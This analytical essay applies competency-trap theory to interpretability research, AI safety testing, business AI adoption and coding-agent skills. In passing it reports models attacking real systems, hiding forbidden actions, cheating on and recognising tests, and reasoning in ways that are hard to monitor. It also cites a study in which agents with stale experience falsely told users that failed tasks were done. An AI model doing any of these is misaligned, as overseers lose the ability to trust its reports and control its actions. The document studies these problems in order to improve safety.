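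Contrary evidence already exists. Tigges and colleagues had kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. So even if each neuron is readable, a person trying to follow a large model has far more of them to read.

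Researchers gave up on neurons, which now look like a neglected alternative, because the early results were poor and a persuasive theory explained why. This happened before anyone had much skill with autoencoders, so the neglect did not begin as a competency trap. It is closer to the mistake that Denrell and Le Mens describe, of dropping an underrated option, though skill with autoencoders may have prolonged it. Shone and Dunlap note that few of today's interpretability tools use neurons, so researchers have certainly gained more experience with other methods.

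Turning away from neurons may have been less of a mistake than it now appears. By Cammarata's own account, networks became easier to read after researchers had turned away, because engineers improved the networks' design for reasons other than readability. Researchers correctly described InceptionV1's last layer as unreadable, but they were wrong to generalize from it.

No one has shown that neurons have higher potential, either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared them with established tools on safety tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results are encouraging for a method that needs no extra training and has had little recent work, but they fall far short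 of showing that the field spent years on the wrong tools.

### A change of priorities

Meanwhile, the largest teams changed course for reasons that had little to do with neurons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. Its team had aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

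Lindsey says the team changed direction mainly because the need has grown. Anthropic's models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. This resembles the rise in aspirations that Levinthal and March say can break a success trap. The team changed direction despite having spent years building skill at taking models apart, which counts against a strong trap.

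The new 18-month horizon has its own risk, though. Exploitation is good at producing returns that soon, and if Cammarata is right, Anthropic's team has turned away from full explanation just as it was becoming feasible. But the team still does some basic research on how models think and generalize, and Shone and Dunlap did their work on neurons under an Anthropic programme. On present evidence, the episode looks more like ordinary progress, with one error that took a long time to correct, than an escape from a competency trap.

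### Learning from disasters that have not happened

Companies that test AI models before release have a harder problem than researchers choosing between tools, because the outcomes they most want to prevent are extremely rare. Levinthal and March argue that experience probably makes nuclear safety engineers overestimate their ability to prevent accidents, because major accidents are so rare that most engineers see only successes. (By the same reasoning, scientists probably underestimate their ability, since most of them never make a major discovery.) Organizations then increase the engineers' over-confidence by promoting people with successful records, some of whom were just lucky. The argument is theoretical, and they offer no measurements of engineers' confidence.

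A little arithmetic shows how little a clean record can teach. If each release of a model carries an independent probability p of disaster, the chance of n releases without one is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose a company has made 50 releases. If each carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident, the company had a 95% chance of a clean record. If the risk was 1 in 100, the chance was still 61%. The company could therefore see the same results with a poor safety routine as with an excellent one. Unlike in an ordinary competency trap, the good results may have nothing to do with the routine.

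The comparison with nuclear power is limited because AI companies have many smaller failures to learn from. During one safety test, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testers get feedback from such an incident that they wouldn't get from a clean record. They learn less from it about catastrophes that would happen in other ways, and a company may also be reassured that nothing worse happened.

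### Can the tests keep up?

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* suggests that testing before release is getting harder. Some outside testers say they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with a cap on use, so they can't run large tests in time. Many models already score highly on routine cybersecurity tests, and harder tests are expensive to build because a single undisclosed software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Models also increasingly cheat on tests and recognize when they are being tested, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

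Testers would rather examine models during training. Hobbhahn argues that a capable, misaligned model could do harm inside the company before its release. Testing during training clearly has more potential to prevent that kind of harm, since a test just before release comes too late. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, points out that companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. He thinks the short deadlines, restricted access and high costs all follow from this. The testers are therefore not in a competency trap, because what keeps them from using the method they prefer is a lack of time, money or permission rather than a lack of practice with it.

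A better candidate is checking a model by reading its answers and written reasoning. Companies have a lot of practice at this, but it may be becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The alternative is to inspect the model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, although its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Anthropic is therefore gaining experience with the new method while the old one still works, which an organization in a competency trap fails to do.

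Companies' published safety policies, which set out the tests they will run and the protections they will add, could suffer from the rare-disaster problem too. A requirement that has never caught anything looks like wasted effort, and after enough releases without incident, a company might relax it and call this learning from experience. A company's stated reasons for a revision are therefore more informative than the revision. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This suggests that the clause was a response to competition rather than a result of over-confidence.

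Better execution may not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks Anthropic could fix its operational failings, and that doing so would be enough if safety mainly requires care and competence. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks things look grim for everyone. In competency-trap terms, a company can become very skilled at a safety routine whose potential is too low. But critics who believe this still have to name a routine with higher potential, and nobody has a proven one for controlling AI much more capable than people.

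### Dropping ideas too early

Safety research could also fall into the failure trap of dropping ideas too early, and interpretability shows some signs of this. Researchers turned from neurons to autoencoders, the biggest teams have since moved away from full explanation, and some researchers are now returning to neurons. But many people worked on autoencoders for about three years before the recent changes, so that trial was not hasty. The early study of neurons is a more plausible case of an idea abandoned too soon.

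Researchers have yet to run the trial that neuron-based methods need. A useful one would give teams using neurons and teams using autoencoders the same safety tasks and similar resources, and would run long enough to show which group was still improving.

The choice of method also depends on how much time is left. Some safety researchers expect human-level AI within two years, so a method that would take five years to mature is of little use to them, even if it is better. Similarly, the invented lab would have been right to keep its inferior routine if it had expected only three more periods.

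## Resistance to AI adoption, and AI agents that repeat old routines

Many organizations outside AI research still use little or no AI, and a competency trap could explain some of this. A firm that is good at its current way of working tries AI, gets worse results than usual, and stops before practice improves them.

### How many firms use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17–20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026. A Goldman Sachs tracker put the figure at 25% by December 2026, and above 60% in computing and publishing, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026). Large firms use AI more, so weighting firms by number of employees raises the share. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, this weighting raises the estimate for last winter from 18% to 32%. Gallup found in August 2026 that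 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, though only 16% used it daily.

Low use of AI doesn't show that firms are in a competency trap. Some have no task for AI, some can't afford it and many have never tried it. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that 22.8% of US manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021. Plants most often cited cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers, followed by a lack of expertise. If skill at existing routines were holding plants back, one might expect the most productive plants to use AI least, but past productivity did not predict use. This is only weak evidence against a trap, because productivity is a rough measure of skill. A manager who had wrongly dismissed AI would also sincerely report that the plant had no use for it.

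Firms that do adopt AI may see little return from it. Eight in ten respondents to the survey behind McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) said AI had made them more productive, but the share reporting any contribution to their organization's operating profit had barely moved in a year. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) gives an example that could explain the gap. A software team can draft 4 changes a day, review 5 and integrate 9, so it completes 4. If AI doubles drafting to 8, the team completes only 5, because reviewers can't keep up. If the team also raises review capacity to 8, it completes 8. A firm that tested AI without changing how it reviews work would conclude that AI adds one change a day, when AI with a reorganized team would add four.

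### Losses before gains

The best evidence on what happens after firms adopt AI comes from American factories. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau on two large datasets. One covers individual plants in 2021, and the other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. Most of the AI predated ChatGPT, and firms used it for tasks such as inspecting products, forecasting sales and predicting when machines would need maintenance.

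McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the inputs a plant uses. Plants choose whether to adopt AI, so this comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect from differences in adoption that depended on whether a plant had enough AI expertise. This gave a loss of about 44%, though the direction of the result is more convincing than its size. The estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on such expertise, and it assumes that the expertise affects productivity only through AI use.

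Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while the sector's employment fell by 1.5%. Both figures exclude businesses that closed. The data don't include the year each plant adopted AI, so they can't be used to determine how long the losses last.

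Older plants accounted for much of the initial loss, as the theory of competency traps would predict, since they have more skill at the old routine to lose. About half of their loss was associated with giving up management practices that had worked well. McElheran and colleagues describe a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve production. They suggest that AI may disrupt this kind of system. These plants seem to have lost some of their skill at the routines they stopped using, whereas in the invented lab that skill did not change.

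An older plant therefore has more reason to stop early. But the study didn't observe plants abandoning AI because of poor results, and it found the clearest later gains among younger plants. If older plants never make up their losses, they would be right to refuse AI. Some of the initial loss was also a switching cost. Plants using AI held more unfinished goods and bought more robots, which suggests that they were rebuilding their production lines as well as learning to use AI.

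### Users who give up too soon

Individual users can stop too early as well. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, studied the web browsing of 1,344 Americans who used ChatGPT at least twice in its first six months. They modelled each search for information as a choice between ChatGPT and a search engine. People know what a search engine is worth to them, but they have to learn ChatGPT's value from experience, and any single use can be unusually good or bad. If one leaves out what they learn from the news, a user's estimate of that value after n uses is

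m_n = (1 − w)v_0 + w s̄, where w = n / (n + σ_s²/σ_0²)

Here v_0 is the user's first guess, s̄ is the average experience over the n uses, σ_s² measures how much individual experiences vary, and σ_0² measures how unsure the user was at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio σ_s²/σ_0² is 100. After ten uses, experience has a weight of 9% and the first guess 91%. After 300 uses, the weight of experience rises to 75%. The average of only ten uses also depends heavily on luck.

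Ma and colleagues fitted the model to their data and simulated a longer period. Slow learners who had a few bad experiences at the start went back to the search engine and never found out that ChatGPT was better for them. They call this a belief trap. Slow learners fell into it much more often than fast learners, even when ChatGPT was worth the same to both. A training programme of 200 to 400 uses lowered the slow learners' risk to about that of the fast learners. Reading news about AI at the average rate would have taken two to four years to do the same.

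The fitted model predicts the belief trap, but the researchers did not observe people falling into it. Their sample excludes 42 people who used ChatGPT only once, some of whom may have given up this way. In the model, practice makes users better at judging ChatGPT but no better at using it, so the belief trap is the error that Denrell and Le Mens describe, dropping an underrated option, rather than a full competency trap. People who practise with a real chatbot probably improve at both.

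Experienced workers might resist AI simply because it helps them less. Ma and colleagues found that users with some college education or stronger English learned ChatGPT's value faster but gained less from each use, perhaps because they were already good at finding information. In earlier trials that they review, workers with less expertise gained more from AI on set tasks, although other studies found that AI widened the differences between workers. Most of these trials were short and required people to use the tool, so they can't show whether an expert who gains little in the first session would gain more after 300 uses. A better test would follow experts and less experienced workers for months and let them stop using the tool.

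### General Motors' seat bracket

An organization can also leave a good AI design unused even when it knows the design is good. General Motors used Autodesk software to redesign a car's seat-belt bracket. By Autodesk's account, the software produced more than 150 alternatives to the usual bracket, which is made of eight pieces welded together. GM chose a single piece of 3D-printed stainless steel that was 40% lighter and 20% stronger.

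*Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (McClure and Gerdau, 2026) says the bracket never entered production because GM had built its supply chain for stamped steel. It gives no source for this, and Motor Authority called the bracket a proof of concept when GM announced it, so GM may never have meant to produce it.

If McClure and Gerdau are right, the obstacle was a switching cost. GM's engineers had not underrated the design, and more practice with the software would only have given them more shapes that their suppliers couldn't make. Toyota has had the same difficulty with a seat frame. According to Autodesk's *Toyota brings a generative design seat frame to the next level*, the new frame needs 3D printing, which makes it more expensive, while established methods already make frames efficiently.

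Lack of practice also matters, but more in manufacturing than in design. GM has since put three small 3D-printed parts, two air ducts and a wiring bracket, into its Cadillac Blackwing cars. Gardner Business Media reports that GM looks for such "pathfinder" parts so it can start working through the problems of 3D printing before it can use the process at full scale.

### When refusing AI is right

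Sometimes AI is worse at the job. McClure and Gerdau cite a study by the research organization RAND, which interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. One of the five main causes was that companies applied AI to problems too difficult for current technology. If a tool can't do the task, practice won't help, and a firm that drops it has correctly learned that it doesn't work.

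McClure and Gerdau think such cases are the minority. In the RAND study, 84% of the interviewees from industry named leadership failures as the primary cause, but technical staff may be more willing to blame managers than their own tools. In another survey that McClure and Gerdau cite, firms with AI experience reported more problems with technical fit and regulation than newcomers did. The experienced firms may have been attempting harder things, but one would not expect this result if most firms only needed a little practice.

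AI also improves quickly, so a sound decision not to adopt it can become outdated. A firm that tested a model two years ago and found it inferior to its own routine learned little about the models on sale now. If it still relies on that test, it may be neglecting a tool that is now better than the routine. Repeating the test periodically with the same tasks would cost much less than adopting AI throughout the firm.

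### Writing old routines into AI agents

Adopting AI may also preserve a firm's old routines. Coding agents don't know how a particular company names its files, releases its software or deals with a breakdown, so companies have begun to write this down in packages called skills. *Knowledge Activation*, the paper that warns of a competency trap in this practice, describes 87 such skills in use at Yahoo. In a survey, 67 Yahoo engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week.

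Savings like these are a good reason to use skills, but they also give the company an incentive to keep whatever procedures it wrote down first. A new engineer may ask why the company releases software a certain way, whereas an agent with a skill will usually follow it without asking.

Two of the framework's safeguards are relevant to this risk. Skills contain validators, which are scripts that check an agent's work against the company's standards. Engineers also maintain the skills together as a shared resource, and the paper draws on research about balancing exploration and exploitation to discuss how to sustain this. Validators do little against a competency trap because they test whether the agent met the existing standard. They could even deepen the trap, since an agent that found a better procedure might fail the check. Shared maintenance is more promising, provided someone has time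 to try alternatives as well as correct mistakes.

### Agents that stop checking

An agent's own experience can cause similar trouble. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a simple calendar, task list and mail service over 12,624 episodes. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. An agent completed a task on one version and then received a similar task on the same version or the other, with no warning if the version changed. For comparison, some agents did only the final task.

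In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting and correctly listed the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests", and the tool description provided with the agent's next task showed the new name. The agent still wrote "attendees". The service accepted the request but ignored the unrecognized field, so it stored a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user it had scheduled the event.

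The table shows how often agents completed the final task. Incomplete documentation gave the range of a setting but not its meaning. For example, it might list priority as 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 is the highest.

| Agent's experience | Incomplete documentation | Complete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| Still valid | 100% | 100% |
| Out of date | 23% | 26–49% |

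Experience was very useful to the agents while it was valid, but worse than no experience once conditions changed. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agents told the user that the task was done. A company that relied on its agents' reports would see almost no sign of these failures.

The agents failed because they stopped checking. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience checked it every time before making a change. Agents with experience did so in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was valid. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the tool's description but used it anyway, reasoning that the tool had "accepted duration_minutes before". Success after a change fell as experience increased, from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

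Agents also failed when they kept their experience in files or skills, though less often than when it stayed in the conversation. Agents recorded the old usage in 92% of the notes they wrote to accompany a skill. Companies that let agents write their own skills therefore risk preserving old usage.

### A routine that has become wrong

Xu and colleagues compare their result to the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which people keep using a method that has worked for them even when a simpler one is available. Chess experts who know a familiar solution keep looking at it even while they say they are searching for a better one. Xu and colleagues compare only behaviour and do not claim that people and models share a mechanism.

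Einstellung is closer to a competency trap than experience rot is. In Einstellung, the familiar method still works, but it was inferior to the simpler one from the start. In Xu and colleagues' tests of experience rot, the agent's first method was correct until the service changed, and then it failed outright. The agents also did not need practice to use the new version, since those without experience nearly always succeeded on the first attempt when the documentation was complete. Experience rot therefore fails one of the four checks, but as in a competency trap, success with a familiar routine reduces the search for another.

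The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Looking at the result can show that an agent's routine has become wrong, but not that an organization is in a competency trap, because the organization's old routine still works.

### What helped the agents

Telling agents that the service had changed barely helped. When the documentation was complete, adding a version number and an update notice raised success only from 46% to 50%. Putting an instruction to read the documentation in the system prompt, the general instructions an agent receives at the start, lowered success to 29%. Agents followed the instruction in the earlier task but mostly ignored it in the final one. It worked very well when it came with the final request, but only if the documentation contained the answer.

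| Added to the final request | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
| Check the stored result afterwards | 91% | 69% |

Checking the result was the most reliable fix, but it took 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about 3 when agents had valid experience. Having the service return what it had stored after every change took 4.6 calls per task and raised success from 45% to 79%, although some agents saw the wrong result and still did nothing.

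Agents also learned from examples to check their work. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, agents checked their work in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%. This suggests that a company should include a checking step alongside the procedure in its skills.

The tasks were short, with one silent change each, and all six models ran in the same basic setup. Many real services would return an error instead, which an agent could hardly miss. The models also differed. Qwen3.8-Flash, for example, checked every result and nearly always recovered.

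Regularly deleting old experience would avoid some of these failures but would also discard what is still valid. Wang's simulations of teams of people and agents show both effects. When conditions stayed the same, teams that kept all their evidence about which workflow was best earned 0.480 per task, while teams that discarded it earned 0.452. When the ranking of the workflows reversed, the old evidence delayed the switch to the new best one. How long a firm should keep its agents' notes therefore depends on how often its tools and tasks change.
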